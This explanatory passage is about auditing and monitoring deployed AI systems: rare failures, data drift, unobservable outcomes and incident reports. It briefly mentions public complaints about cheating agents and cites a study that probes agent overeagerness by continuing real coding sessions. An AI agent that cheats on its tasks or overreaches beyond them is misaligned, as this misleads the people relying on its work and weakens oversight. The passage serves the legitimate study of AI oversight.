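Some flaws are too rare for an audit to catch. An audit of 1,000 typical conversations will probably miss a dangerous answer that a chatbot gives once in 10,000, but a million real conversations would contain about 100 such answers. Other flaws don't exist until after release. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the inputs may drift, people may find new uses for a system, and the system's outputs may change how people behave.

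Monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs and results for changes while people use it. Results are often the hardest to check. A bank that rejects farmers never learns which of them would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records whether rejecting them was a mistake unless it lends to some of them anyway. A hospital may also count a correct sepsis alert as false if the alert leads a doctor to treat the infection in time, because the patient never develops sepsis.

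Incident reports describe failures that nobody thought to measure and the circumstances in which they happened. Like the public complaints about cheating agents, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and investigators need logs and often the model itself to find the cause. But auditors can use them to decide what to test next. Auditors can also build tests from records of ordinary use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from public recordings of real coding sessions and has an auditor continue them for several turns, so nobody has to invent the starting situation.
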